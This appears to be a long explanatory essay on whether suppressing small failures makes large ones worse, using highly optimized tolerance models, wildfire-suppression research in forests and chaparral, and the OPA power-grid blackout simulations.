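Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a very crude picture of evolution, and its regular cycle of crashes depends on the guaranteed places. But the hares' mistake doesn't depend on biology. Removing a barrier helps in almost every generation and does harm in very few, so anyone who judges a protection by its recent record will tend to remove it. Stromberg and Carlson found something similar in a model of the immune system, which adapts over a lifetime to the infections it has met. In their model, immunity declines with age because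 of that adaptation, without any particular type of cell having to deteriorate.

### What a shorter tail costs

Even the tortoises are willing to accept an occasional huge loss, because they count a fire that burns 500 trees as exactly as bad as 500 fires that burn one tree each. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, argue that a sensible forester would not. They give the forester a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, equal to

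u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α,

where s is the fraction of the forest that burns. At α = 1 every lost tree counts the same, which is ordinary HOT. Lower values of α give more weight to large losses, and at zero or below, losing the entire forest is infinitely bad.

The risk-averse forester accepts somewhat larger losses from common sparks and puts more firebreaks where sparks are rare. Small fires still follow the power law, but the probability of larger fires now drops sharply well below the size of the whole forest. In simulations on a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the mean yield was 0.904 under ordinary HOT, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. The forester gives up less than two percentage points of average yield to make near-total losses very unlikely.

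Newman and colleagues note that risk aversion could raise the average loss more in other models, including Doyle and Carlson's resource model. The two-shock example gives an idea of the size of the increase. Minimising the average squared loss, a simple form of risk aversion, makes protection proportional to the cube root of probability. The rare shock then gets 18% of the protection instead of 9%. Its loss falls from 11 to 5.6, while the loss from a common shock rises from 1.1 to 1.2. The average loss rises by about 5%, from 1.20 to 1.26.

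Giving up that 5% also provides some protection against a wrong estimate. If the rare shock has a probability of 0.1, the risk-averse design averages 1.66, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary optimised design and 1.6 for the best possible one. Newman and colleagues conjectured that their forests would benefit in the same way, because smaller patches limit the damage from a gap in a firebreak or a change in where sparks land.

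As another option, Carlson and Doyle suggest planting fewer trees than would maximise yield. This also reduces yield somewhat, but it leaves room to protect against flaws or several sparks at once.

### What each theory predicts for suppression

Under both self-organized criticality (SOC) and highly optimized tolerance (HOT), suppressing small failures can make large ones worse, but for different reasons, so the two theories imply different responses for a designer.

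| | SOC | HOT |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a failure large | An ordinary trigger happens to spread through a system near its critical point | A rare shock hits a place with little protection |
| Whether structure matters | Small changes in layout hardly alter the statistics | A single gap in a barrier can greatly enlarge a failure |
| Effect of suppressing small failures | Large ones become more frequent, unless the unreleased load leaves in some other way | Rare shocks do more damage if protection moves away from them, but not if the protection is new |
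| When the harm begins | Once enough load has built up | As soon as protection moves, though nobody may notice until a rare shock arrives |
| What a designer can do | Remove load, or release it through small failures | Add protection, reserve more of it for rare shocks, and question the estimated probabilities |

In the sandpile model of Noël and colleagues, allowing more small failures helps prevent large ones, because sand that no longer leaves in small cascades has to leave in large ones. Nothing accumulates in the resource model, so allowing more common failures helps only if protection is moved from them to the rare ones. Otherwise, it only increases the number of small failures.

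Under SOC, a manager can watch the load for warning signs, but under HOT the load may stay constant and failures may be few right up to the disaster. The manager of a HOT system therefore has to look for shocks that the system has little protection against, or deliberately test the system with some.

A real system can behave in both ways. In a longer 1999 paper, Carlson and Doyle added deliberate design to a sandpile, and its behaviour changed completely. The controllers that steer or trigger avalanches in other sandpiles are also a kind of designer. Some advocates of SOC go further and treat optimisation as a cause of criticality. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) attributes the fragility of just-in-time supply chains and tightly packed timetables to optimisation, which removes the slack that would stop disruptions from spreading. *Non-Equilibrium Economics*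 (2026) adds that firms with enough alternative suppliers can escape the fragile state entirely.

This differs from Carlson and Doyle's model, where forests pass straight through the critical density as they improve, because the optimisers do different things. In the model, a forester builds barriers that keep each fire small even when the forest is full. A company that cuts its stocks to save money is removing barriers, so each delay is more likely to cause another.

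### Doubts about the theory

Other processes also produce power laws, so finding one is poor evidence for HOT, though *Complex Systems* (2011), a survey of the field, suggests that HOT may fit observations better than SOC in some cases. HOT systems also don't always produce power laws. Marković and Gros point out that a HOT system has no heavy tail if shocks are equally likely everywhere or all fall within one small area. Newman and colleagues' risk-averse forester doesn't produce a full power law either, so predicting one also requires assuming that the designer is indifferent to risk.

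Different versions of HOT predict power laws of different steepness. Newman and colleagues solved the forest model for firebreaks that vary smoothly across the land, and found that the chance of a fire reaching size s falls as s^(−3/2), whereas in records of real fires it falls roughly as s^(−1/2). The resource model does give s^(−1/2) for a two-dimensional forest. *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* (Manning, Carlson and Doyle, 2005) traces the difference to how densely the barriers are packed. In a one-dimensional model, the slope was steeper among small events, where barriers are close together, and shallower among large events, where barriers are few. This accounts for the mismatch, but it also means that a matching slope is weak evidence for HOT unless someone has checked how dense the barriers are.

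Testing the other signatures is more informative. Carlson and Doyle suggest making small rearrangements, or replacing specialised parts with more random ones, to see whether the system's behaviour changes radically. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) similarly varied the parameters of three computer models of how cells grow and divide, to find which mechanisms were robust and which were fragile. The fragile ones included targets of drugs in cancer trials. These results support the combination of robustness and fragility without relying on a power law, though only in models of cells.

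Another objection is that large systems seldom have a single designer. Doyle and Carlson concede that no one had deliberately optimised the websites and forests whose data they fitted. They argue that the fit holds as long as the departures from the optimum at different sites are roughly unrelated.

To study what happens with many designers, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, divided a forest of 128 by 128 sites among between 1 and 16,384 owners, each looking after only their own trees. When planting was free, the total yield with up to 64 owners was only slightly lower than with a single owner, but with 4,096 owners it was close to zero.

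With an intermediate number of owners, the forest is less vulnerable to a change in where lightning strikes. A single planner leaves the low-risk areas almost without firebreaks, but an owner there has to worry about fire spreading from next door and cuts some anyway, often in cooperation with neighbours. The placement of firebreaks therefore depends less on where lightning usually strikes. Fire sizes do become heavier-tailed as the number of owners grows. Still, Vorobeychik and colleagues found intermediate cases that were robust to the expected lightning and not very fragile to a change in it, which weakens the idea that robustness to expected conditions always requires fragility to changed ones.

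The resource model also assumes that protection has no effect on how often each shock occurs. This is reasonable for lightning but not for an attacker, who can look for the weakest point. An attacker facing the optimised design in the two-shock example would choose the rare shock every time and cause a loss of 11. The equal split would limit that loss to 2, although it has the worst average loss of the four designs when shocks come at their expected rates.

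## Wildfire suppression in forests and shrublands

Much of the load in a forest lies on the ground, where it is easy to see. When crews put out a fire, the dead wood, shrubs and saplings that it would have burned remain. This fuel build-up may make a later fire burn hotter.

Suppression can also remove the patchwork of recently burned ground where a spreading fire might have died out. A fire may then grow larger, even if no hectare burns hotter than before.

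The suppression bias arises because crews put out the mild fires and leave those that burn in extreme weather, so it does not depend on fuel building up or time passing. Under all three mechanisms, most of the fires people see are severe, which makes the mechanisms easy to confuse. Of the three, only fuel build-up and the loss of the patchwork could make large fires more frequent.

### Measuring the suppression bias

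Kreider and colleagues designed their simulation so that no fire could affect a later one. Each fire starts on a random day of a 150-day season, with its own sequence of wind and fuel moisture, on a slope with the same fuel everywhere. It spreads as an ellipse, at a speed calculated from the wind, moisture and fuel using standard equations. The simulation runs each fire under five suppression policies, with the same ignition and weather, so any difference in the results comes from the policy.

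Under three of the policies (moderate, high and maximum suppression), crews arrive four hours, two hours and one hour after a fire starts, respectively, and try to contain it. Their chance of success falls as the fire's intensity and size increase. If the fire escapes, they reduce the distance it spreads each day by a proportion that falls as intensity rises, to nearly zero for the most intense fires. Under "progressive" suppression, crews skip the early attack and work harder on intense fires than on mild ones, up to the intensity at which their work no longer has any effect. The fifth policy is no suppression.

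To compare the bias with climate change and fuel build-up, Kreider and colleagues ran the model at 25 levels of dryness with fuel held constant, then at 25 levels of fuel with dryness held constant. Each set of levels covers 240 years of change and used five million simulated fires. They took the rate of drying from projections for the United States under a high-emissions scenario, and the rate of fuel build-up from a model of western forests.

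Maximum suppression raised average severity, a measure of how much vegetation and soil organic matter a fire destroys where it burns, by just over 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Without suppression, the same increase took 102 years of drying or 102 years of fuel build-up. Maximum suppression also more than doubled, on average, the proportion of each fire that burned at high severity. Progressive suppression lowered average severity slightly, by about as much as reversing 17 years of drying or 14 years of fuel build-up. These equivalents depend on the assumed rates of drying and fuel build-up. If the climate dried half as fast, the 102 years of drying would become about 204.

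Suppression reduced the total area burned, but made the annual burned area grow faster as conditions worsened. With increasing dryness, burned area doubled every 14 years under maximum suppression and every 39 years without any. With increasing fuel, it doubled every 19 years under maximum suppression and every 94 years without any. Kreider and colleagues argue that this faster change puts more strain on people and ecosystems, which are adapted to familiar conditions.

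However, the faster growth starts from a much lower level. In the model, crews can only shorten the distance a fire spreads, so no fire becomes larger than it would have been without them. Suppression therefore cannot increase the number of fires above any fixed size or the total area burned at high severity. It makes fires "more severe" only in the sense that the area that still burns does so at a higher average severity.

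The simulated pattern resembles the American record. The largest 1% of fires account for 98% of the area burned in the United States and 91% in the model under maximum suppression. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that the model may overestimate what crews achieve when many fires burn at once and there are too few people to fight them. The model also leaves out the extra fuel that suppression creates, so they consider their estimate of suppression's total effect conservative.

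### Fuel build-up in dry conifer forests

The case for fuel build-up is strongest in dry conifer forests, especially ponderosa pine forests in the western United States. *Historic Fire Regime in Southern California Shrublands* (Keeley and Fotheringham, 2001) notes that scars on the trees show low-intensity fires were common there before European colonisation, and that crews largely kept fire out during the twentieth century. The old fires burned along the ground, clearing fallen wood and saplings but rarely reaching the treetops. Without them, young trees grow up under the old ones and give flames a way to climb. *Large, high-intensity fire events in southern California shrublands* (Keeley and Zedler, 2009) rejects fuel build-up as the cause of large shrubland fires, but considers it most applicable to ponderosa pine in the south-west and longleaf pine in the south-east.

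Fitch, D'Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Wildland Fuels Management Would Not Have Saved Us*, attribute the accumulation of fuel to logging and the end of burning by Indigenous people as well as to suppression. They also point out that a warmer and drier climate makes the same fuel burn more readily. Because all of these causes increase fire activity, its rise in California's conifer forests is not enough to show how much suppression contributed.

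Studies that try to isolate the effect of suppression have mixed results. Hai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 of them in *How Does Fire Suppression Alter the Wildfire Regime?* One, on a pine forest site in New Mexico, linked suppression to more intense fires even in mild weather. Simulations of conifer forest in north-eastern China produced fewer but more intense fires under heavy suppression. In a study of the Sierra National Forest in California, however, ending suppression greatly increased the number of large fires. That study covered less than 25 years, which gives fuel little time to build up, but in a simulation of more than a century in the Lake Tahoe basin, suppression reduced the area burned and raised the proportion of low-intensity fires. So even in conifer forests, it is far from certain that suppression makes large fires more frequent.

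If too much fuel is the problem, burning some of it under controlled conditions should help. Crews can light a prescribed fire in mild weather, or let a wildfire burn under supervision, which foresters call managed fire. Fitch and colleagues think that thinning and the return of ground fires can reduce the potential for fast, severe fires in conifer forests that have had no ground fires for a century. Hai and colleagues review one simulation of sites in the United States, France and Spain in which the total area burned was the same with suppression, prescribed burning or neither, but suppression made the fires more intense and prescribed burning made them less intense.

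Evidence from real managed fires is harder to interpret. Kreider and colleagues cite studies which found that fires were less severe and left a greater variety of burned patches in protected areas, where crews tend to fight fires less. These findings are consistent with both fuel build-up and the suppression bias, and protected areas may differ from other forests in other ways.

Deliberate burning also has drawbacks. It produces smoke more often, and some prescribed fires escape, as one did at Cerro Grande in New Mexico in 2000.

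### The dispute over chaparral

Fires in chaparral, the dense evergreen shrubland on the hills of southern California, kill everything above ground, so they leave no long series of scars like those on ponderosa pines. Researchers have had to use maps, newspapers and sediment to argue about chaparral's fire history.

In 1983 Richard Minnich, a geographer, compared satellite images of fires on both sides of the Mexican border from 1972 to 1980. He concluded that large fires occurred only on the Californian side, and he blamed suppression, since Mexico did little to fight fires. In his account, frequent small fires in Baja California maintain a patchwork of stands of different ages, and stands younger than 20 or 30 years contain too little dead material to carry a fire. Californian crews had let the patches merge into wide expanses of old brush by putting out small fires.

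Keeley and Fotheringham noticed that Minnich's map included two fires from outside the study period, in 1932 and 1970, which were the largest in California's history. Both came from American records that had no Mexican equivalent. Without these two fires, the contrast between the two sides of the border was far weaker. The two sides also differ in ways other than fire suppression. On the Mexican side, people cause up to five times as many fires, cattle graze much of the brush, and comparable places can get half as much rain, so fuel probably grows back more slowly. The Santa Ana winds, which drive the largest Californian fires each autumn, also weaken towards the south.

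Large fires also burned in California long before people could suppress many small ones. Keeley and Zedler collected 108 newspaper reports from the nineteenth century, many of them about the Santiago Canyon Fire of 1889, which they believe was the largest in the state's history. Goforth and Minnich thought the newspapers had exaggerated. In *Evidence, Exaggeration, and Error in Historical Accounts of Chaparral Wildfires in California* (2007), they used insurance claims and reports of damaged property to estimate that the fire extended only about 15 kilometres. Keeley and Zedler reply that hardly anyone lived in the mountains where much of it burned, so there was little to insure, and that according to the newspapers it had spread 40 kilometres by the first evening.

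Charcoal from the seabed off Santa Barbara provides a record of fires that doesn't depend on reporters' accounts, which can be exaggerated. It shows several massive fires per century over 560 years, with no change in frequency when Europeans settled the area or when fire suppression began.

Goforth and Minnich also argued that suppression disrupted the patchwork almost immediately and so caused even the large fires of the early twentieth century. Keeley and Zedler tested this claim on two of those fires. The 1919 Ravenna Fire burned about 30,000 hectares, where crews had put out a single lightning fire since records began in 1911. The 1932 Matilija Fire burned 89,000 hectares, where crews had put out two lightning fires in 22 years.

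Keeley and Zedler report no significant change over 130 years in how often fires larger than 10,000 hectares occurred. Their long record and fixed size threshold provide nearly what a good test case needs, but their published regression tests whether these fires became larger over time rather than more frequent. They also report that four of the eight fires above 50,000 hectares had happened in the previous five years. They suggest that long droughts caused this by killing branches and whole shrubs, which left dead fuel that flying embers could ignite.

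Young stands were a poor barrier to fire. Of the roughly 280,000 hectares that burned in southern California in 2007, more than 30,000 had already burned in 2003. The small plants that grow after a fire dry out every summer and carry flames well in a strong wind.

The patchwork may not persist even where nobody fights fires. Suppose brush can burn once it is 20 years old, and two neighbouring patches are 20 and 10 years old. If a spark lands on the older patch now, the fire stops at the younger one, and the patches still differ in age. If no spark lands for ten years, both patches can burn, and the next fire burns both and leaves them the same age. In simulations by Keeley and Zedler, a realistic patchwork emerged only when sparks were plentiful and something other than the age of the brush also limited the size of fires.

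Minnich and Franco-Vizcaíno (2009), in *A probabilistic view of chaparral and forest fire regimes in southern California*, responded with an argument about both weather and fuel. They argued that before suppression, fires burned for months through mostly ordinary summer and autumn weather. Because crews now put out those fires, large areas burn only in rare spells of extreme weather, and through more uniform fuel than before. Their point about weather is essentially the suppression bias that Kreider and colleagues measured 15 years later.

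Minnich and Franco-Vizcaíno may well be right that slow summer fires have become rarer. That would make extreme fires a larger share of the total, but it would not explain an increase in their number. Keeley and Fotheringham even suspect that some of the largest fires in the past began as slow summer fires that were still burning when the Santa Ana winds arrived in September. The evidence favours the view of Keeley and his co-authors that suppression has not made large chaparral fires more frequent.

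### After the Los Angeles fires of 2025

In January 2025, fires driven by Santa Ana winds destroyed more than 10,000 homes around Los Angeles and killed more than two dozen people. Within weeks, Fitch and other University of California researchers argued that clearing or burning the surrounding vegetation would not have prevented the disaster. In their view, large shrubland fires are limited by how often something ignites the brush during extreme wind, since there is nearly always enough fuel. They found no significant trend over 40 years in the area burned in coastal southern California.

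They consider fuel breaks, strips where crews have removed most of the vegetation, useful mainly as places from which to fight a fire. In a study they cite, only 1% of the breaks that a fire reached stopped it without firefighters present, compared with 46% when crews were there. In very strong winds, crews may be unable to work on the breaks safely and aircraft may be unable to support them.

More burning could increase the danger in chaparral. If chaparral burns twice within 15 to 20 years, many shrubs die before they can set seed, and non-native grasses that ignite easily and burn fast replace them. Dry conifer forests have the opposite problem, too little fire, and Fitch and colleagues warn against applying the remedy for one to the other. They recommend making houses fire-resistant, clearing the ground immediately around them, improving planning and reducing accidental ignitions.

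Keeley and Fotheringham report that wildfires destroyed 3,802 structures in California in the 60 years before 1980 and more than twice as many in the next 14 years, over eight times the yearly rate. They attribute the growing losses mainly to cities spreading into flammable land, so the losses don't show that fires have become larger or more frequent.

### Yellowstone and the physicists' forest

Physicists sometimes call the idea that suppression leads to giant fires the "Yellowstone effect", after the fires of 1988, which affected about a third of Yellowstone National Park. The idea comes from a model, related to the sandpile, in which trees grow at random on a grid like Carlson and Doyle's. When sparks are rare, the trees have time to form huge connected clusters, so the fires that do start are much larger. Suppression is supposed to have had the same effect in Yellowstone.

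Most ecologists who have studied Yellowstone do not accept fire suppression as the main explanation for the 1988 fires. Much of the park is high, cool lodgepole pine forest, which naturally burns in large, intense fires a century or more apart. Crews had fought fires there effectively for only a few decades before the park began to let some lightning fires burn in 1972. That is short compared with the natural gap between fires, so suppression probably added little fuel. The summer of 1988 was also exceptionally dry and windy. Hai and colleagues' review includes a simulation of Grand Teton National Park, just south of Yellowstone, in which letting fires burn did not alter how a warmer climate changed the fires and the forest.

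The forest-fire model also fits the sizes of real fires poorly. In the model, the chance that a fire reaches size s falls roughly as s^(−0.15), much more slowly than in real records. *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (Moritz, Morais and colleagues, 2005) found that records from Australia, Alaska and the rest of the United States instead match the resource model of highly optimized tolerance (HOT). But a detailed simulation of shrubland fires near Los Angeles, with no optimisation built in, produced the same curve. Moritz and colleagues accept that the fit does not prove HOT is the mechanism.

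The simulation also supports the warning about grass. When flammable non-native grasses grew after each fire, they burned again so easily that shrubs could not return, and eventually most fires covered nearly the whole landscape. In that case, too much fire caused the large fires, and suppression would have helped prevent them.

### Strong suppression in Catalonia

Around 2000, fire crews in Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain, began to predict how each fire would behave and to use controlled fires against it. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues (2013) fitted a model to the period from 1975 to 1988, when firefighting was weak, and then ran it for 2000 to 2010 with the actual number of fire-prone summers. Real fires burned about 43,000 hectares in those eleven years, less than in any of the 100 simulations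 without suppression.

In simulations of the following 20 years, strong suppression cut the area burned by up to about 89%. Large fires (over 500 hectares) accounted for 82–85% of the burned area without suppression and 68–73% with it. These figures imply that the area burned by large fires fell by up to roughly 90%.

The share of large fires therefore fell, whereas Kreider and colleagues found that suppression concentrated burned area in the largest fires. The models differ in what crews can do. In the Catalan model, crews stop a fire wherever it spreads slowly enough, which cuts many large fires short. They are also just as effective when many fires burn at once, which Brotons and colleagues warn might not be true of real crews. In the windy north-east of Catalonia, the actual fire record was compatible with simulations without suppression, so crews may have achieved much less there.

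The Catalan model is also unlikely to detect delayed harm. It draws the potential size of each fire from the 1975–1988 record, so built-up fuel can speed a fire's spread but cannot make the fire larger than that record allows. Twenty years may also be too short for much fuel to build up.

Simulations by Brotons and colleagues give some support to the idea that suppression removes a patchwork of burned ground that would help limit later fires. When simulated crews used ground that had burned in the previous 15 years as a place to stop fires, the burned area fell by about 9%. They point out that effective suppression leaves fewer such places for crews to use later.

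### When the claim holds for fire

Hai and colleagues reviewed studies covering 50 areas. The results supported the claim that suppression makes later fires worse in 19 areas and did not in 20, while the other 11 lacked the necessary data. Nearly half of the supporting results came from studies covering more than a century. Studies covering 25 years or less produced only a tenth of the supporting results but 40% of the opposing ones. One would expect this difference if the harm takes decades to appear, but Hai and colleagues did not test it statistically.

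They counted any increase in the size or intensity of fires as support, so some of the 19 may show only a composition effect.

Suppression is most likely to make large fires more frequent or more intense where several conditions hold together:

- A shortage of fuel used to stop fires or keep them mild. This was true of dry conifer forests, but not of chaparral in a Santa Ana wind.
- Crews keep fire out for much longer than the usual gap between fires. In Yellowstone they had not done so for long enough, and in much of southern California people start so many fires that the brush burns more often than it used to.
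- Little else removes the fuel. Prescribed fire, managed fire, grazing and decay all make suppression safer.
- Crews still fail in the worst weather. If they could stop nearly every fire, as in the Catalan simulation, the extra fuel would seldom burn.

Even where all of these hold, there is better evidence that fires become more intense than that more land burns. In a study of Alaskan forest that Hai and colleagues include, suppression became less effective over time, but after 70 years the protected areas still had less fire than those left to burn naturally. Total losses could rise even if less land burns, because a smaller area of intense fire can do more damage than a larger area of mild fire. Kreider, Brotons and their colleagues measured area and severity, not losses, so their results cannot show whether total losses rise.

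## Power grids: blackouts in a model that upgrades itself

In a power grid, the load is the power on each line relative to the most the line can carry, rather than a material that accumulates like dead wood in a forest. It rises as people use more electricity and falls when utilities add capacity. Utilities often decide what to build based on what failed last time, so suppressing small blackouts could raise the load by removing the failures that prompt them to add capacity.

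Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson, Vickie Lynch and David Newman built a simulation to study this. They called it OPA, after their institutions: Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska.

### Slow growth and fast failures

Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, set out the rules. Each simulated day has room for one blackout, at the time of peak demand. Three things change slowly from day to day:

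- Demand grows by 0.005%, or 1.8% a year, the average for the US grid over the two decades before the study. Random daily swings come on top.
- Any line that overloaded during a blackout gains capacity the next day, by a fixed amount of between 1% and 10%.
- When spare generating capacity falls below a set margin, the simulation adds some at randomly chosen power stations, provided that the lines around them can carry the extra power.

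The fast part covers the minutes and hours of a blackout. A line may fail at random, as in a storm. The simulation then calculates the cheapest way to supply everyone, using a simplified version of the circuit laws and treating a unit of unmet demand as 100 times as costly as a unit of generation. Any line within 1% of its limit counts as overloaded and fails with a fixed probability. The simulation removes failed lines, reroutes the power and checks again until no more lines fail.

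### Why the two forces settle near critical loading

When lines are lightly loaded, blackouts and upgrades are rare, so growing demand pushes the loading up. Once the lines are heavily loaded, blackouts become frequent and the upgrades that follow bring the loading back down. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes a run in which the average line settled at about 70% of its capacity.

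For the loading to stay level, capacity has to grow as fast as demand. Roughly,

growth in demand per day = gain per upgrade × blackouts per day × share of lines that overload in an average blackout.

If each upgrade adds 5%, the last two terms must multiply to 0.001, so a typical line has to overload in a blackout about once every 1,000 days. This requirement works like the sand balance in the sandpile. It fixes the total amount of overloading in blackouts, but not whether it comes from many small blackouts or a few large ones. If upgrades add less than about 1%, they can't keep up with demand, and the simulated grid collapses into constant blackouts.

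The balance explains why the loading is steady, and a simpler model that Dobson and colleagues call CASCADE helps explain why it should be steady near a critical point. The model has 1,000 identical parts, each of which fails when its load exceeds 1. Their starting loads are spread evenly between some minimum and 1. A disturbance adds 0.0004 to the load on every part, and each part that fails adds another 0.0004 to all the others.

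| Average starting load | Further failures caused by each failure | Chance that nothing fails | Large cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Very rare, with an exponential fall |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Follow a power law |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | All 1,000 parts fail 80% of the time |

The grid goes from hardly any large cascades to near-certain collapse over a narrow range of load. Blackouts prompt too few upgrades to keep pace with demand when load is well below that range, and far more than enough when it is well above. The load at which upgrades match demand must therefore lie near the critical point.

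OPA seems to behave this way. Carreras and colleagues compared blackout sizes in the self-upgrading grid with those in a fixed grid set to its critical loading, and the two distributions were practically indistinguishable.

### Three ways of preventing blackouts

Newman and colleagues used OPA to test three kinds of mitigation in their 2011 article in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability*.

In one experiment, overloaded lines could not fail until more than about ten were overloaded at once. This rule represents control-room staff who are good at handling small problems. On a standard test network of 118 nodes, blackouts with one to ten failed lines became 40% less frequent. Blackouts with either no failed lines or more than ten became 110% more frequent as a group, and the total number of blackouts fell by only 15%.

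These percentages imply that for every 100 blackouts before the change, about 83 had one to ten failed lines and 17 had either none or more than ten. After the change, there were about 50 in the first group and 35 in the second. If the average cost within each group stayed the same, mitigation raised the total cost as long as a blackout in the second group cost more than about 1.8 times as much as one in the first. A blackout with more than ten failed lines could easily cost that much more, but one with no failed lines might not, and we can't tell from the combined figure how many of the added blackouts had none. However, Dobson and colleagues report the same experiment by number of failed lines, and the larger blackouts did become more frequent.

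The harm took so long to appear that a utility reviewing the policy after ten years would have judged it a success. In a run on a 382-node network, with a threshold of 30 overloaded lines, large blackouts returned only after more than 13 simulated years, as the average loading slowly rose.

Making each overloaded line less likely to fail, regardless of how many others were overloaded, had the opposite effect. Large blackouts became rarer and small ones more frequent. This is probably because tougher lines interrupt a cascade at every stage, whereas the control-room measure stops working once a problem has grown. With fewer large blackouts to prompt upgrades, small ones have to prompt more of them.

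The remaining experiment added reserve generation, which made blackouts rarer but larger. Carreras and colleagues had studied this more closely in 2004 by varying the ratio of reserve generation to the largest daily swing in demand. When the ratio was low, the grid often ran short of power, but few lines failed each time. When it was well above 1, shortages were less of a problem and the lines became the weak point. On a 94-node network, a second cluster of blackouts appeared, with around 17 failed lines each.

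Blackouts with more than 15 failed lines, about a sixth of the lines in that network, made up 0.1% of all blackouts with low reserves and 0.7% with high reserves. Carreras and colleagues convert these shares into one large blackout every 35 years and one every five years. But they assume a blackout every 13 days in both cases, the historical average for the United States, although blackouts in the model become rarer as reserves grow. Part of the sevenfold difference therefore reflects a drop in small blackouts rather than a rise in large ones.

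Their results for the total power delivered are better evidence of harm. The grid delivered less power when reserves were very small, because it ran short, and also when reserves were very large, because so many lines failed in each blackout. But they tested minimum reserve margins from zero to 100%, and the United States has typically had 15–30%.

### What the historical record can confirm

Carreras and colleagues compared OPA with 15 years of North American blackouts, and the simulated blackout sizes closely matched the recorded ones over the range the small test networks could cover. OPA's developers later ran it on a 1,553-node model of the western US grid, with parameters based on that grid's records, and its blackout statistics again resembled the historical ones. Blackout records from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China also have tails that look like power laws, with slopes similar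 to OPA's or somewhat steeper.

Other theories can also match these curves. Stubna and Fowler fitted the North American data with a version of highly optimized tolerance (HOT). According to Dobson and colleagues, the fit improved when the model allowed some protection to be put in the wrong places.

A match in blackout sizes also doesn't show that a real grid would respond to suppression as OPA does. To show that, someone would have to follow a real grid for long enough after a change in policy. OPA took about 20,000 simulated days, or 55 years, to settle, and Carreras and colleagues then collected statistics for another 80,000 days. They concede that it is arguable whether a real grid ever reaches a steady state. Dobson and colleagues call the question open and assume that grids are near a steady state because that is the simplest assumption.

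An analysis from the 1970s found a US blackout every 14 days on average, and later records showed one every 13 days, despite decades of work to prevent them. This suggests that the grid may regulate itself, but the rate could also have stayed steady because better engineering happened to offset greater complexity. Janicka, Sloothaak and Vlasiou (2024), in *Scale-Free Cascading Failures*, conclude that there isn't enough statistical evidence that real grids organize themselves as OPA does.

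Suppression might do harm even in a real grid that never reaches a steady state, since in the 382-node run the large blackouts came back well within the time OPA takes to settle. The trigger for upgrades matters more. In OPA, a line gains capacity only if it overloads during a blackout. Real engineers also respond, though less strongly, to near misses and simulated blackouts, and Carreras and colleagues represent all of these responses with the single upgrade rule. If a utility instead strengthened every line that overloaded, whether or not anyone lost power, preventing a small blackout wouldn't cancel the upgrade, and the loading would be much less likely to creep up.

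### Large cities as the cause of large blackouts

Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, think the power law in blackout sizes has a much simpler cause. City sizes also follow a power law, and blackouts are larger when they hit larger cities.

In one model, each node is a city whose demand is proportional to its population. When enough lines fail, the grid splits into islands, and at least one of them doesn't have enough power. The shortage depends on that island's population, and when city sizes follow a power law, the largest city usually accounts for most of that population. So the tail of blackout sizes has the same slope as the tail of city sizes.

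Suppose a grid has one large city and five places with power stations but almost no demand, and its lines normally run at a fraction λ of their emergency limits. If λ is 0.9, each of the five places supplies 0.9/6, or 15%, of the city's power, and the city generates the rest itself. If a cascade cuts off two of these places, the city loses 30% of its supply. A city ten times as large would lose ten times as much power in the same cascade.

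Nesti and colleagues found very similar slopes for US city populations and for the number of customers affected by US blackouts. Their simulations drew city sizes from a power law with an exponent of 1.37. With that exponent, a blackout ten times as large is about 23 times as rare, compared with only three or four times as rare in OPA. They argue that slopes as shallow as OPA's come from fitting a line to blackouts of all sizes, and that methods designed for the tail give steeper ones. When they drew city sizes from a uniform distribution instead, the heavy tail of blackouts disappeared.

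They also simulated a year of hourly conditions on a model of the German grid. Nearly 98% of blackouts involved only one split in the network when λ was 0.7, and 90% did when λ was 0.9. In a branching process, by contrast, a large blackout builds up from many small steps. However, the German model has a fixed set of cities and fewer than 600 nodes, and they estimate that a power law takes around 10,000 nodes to appear. The German results therefore support the mechanism but not the slope of the power law.

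If city sizes explain why some blackouts are large, upgrades make all big blackouts rarer by about the same proportion. In Nesti and colleagues' formula, the chance of exceeding any large size is proportional to λ raised to the power of the city exponent. Lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.7 would therefore cut that chance by about 29%, or by more if fewer places were also cut off. Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for networks that carry power, traffic or other flows in *Heavy Tails in Dynamic Flow Networks*. Upgrades can make large failures less frequent, but they generally don't change how fast frequency falls with size.

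Janicka and colleagues also show that if the cost of a failure grows as its size to the power δ, the exponent for costs is the exponent for sizes divided by δ. With a size exponent of 1.37 and δ = 1.3, the cost exponent is about 1.05, so costs have a much heavier tail than sizes.

On this account, suppression neither removes the tail nor makes it heavier. But λ stays where the designer sets it, so the model leaves out the slow rise in load that causes the trouble in OPA. If demand grew and utilities built only after blackouts, λ would rise again in this model too, and large blackouts would become more frequent without any change in the slope. So OPA's developers may still be right about how suppression affects the tail, even if Nesti and colleagues are right about why it is heavy.

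Nesti and colleagues doubt that upgrading the network is the best use of money. Blackout duration has a much thinner tail than the number of people affected, so they suggest local generation and storage that could supply people during an outage of a given length. This would reduce people's exposure to blackouts whichever account of large blackouts is correct.

### Have real upgrades moved risk into the tail?

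If they had, one would expect small outages to become rarer, large ones to become more frequent and lines to run closer to their limits. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which is responsible for the reliability of the continent's high-voltage grid, publishes relevant figures.

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) scores each day by how much generation, transmission and customer demand the grid lost. The average daily score each year stayed between 1.29 and 1.47 from 2020 to 2024. The worst day of that period, 15 February 2021, scored 26.1 during a severe cold spell. That day and the next made up 28% of 2021's score for lost demand. The worst day of 2022 scored 11.3, and the worst of 2024 scored 4.7. The extreme days show no sign of getting worse over these five years.

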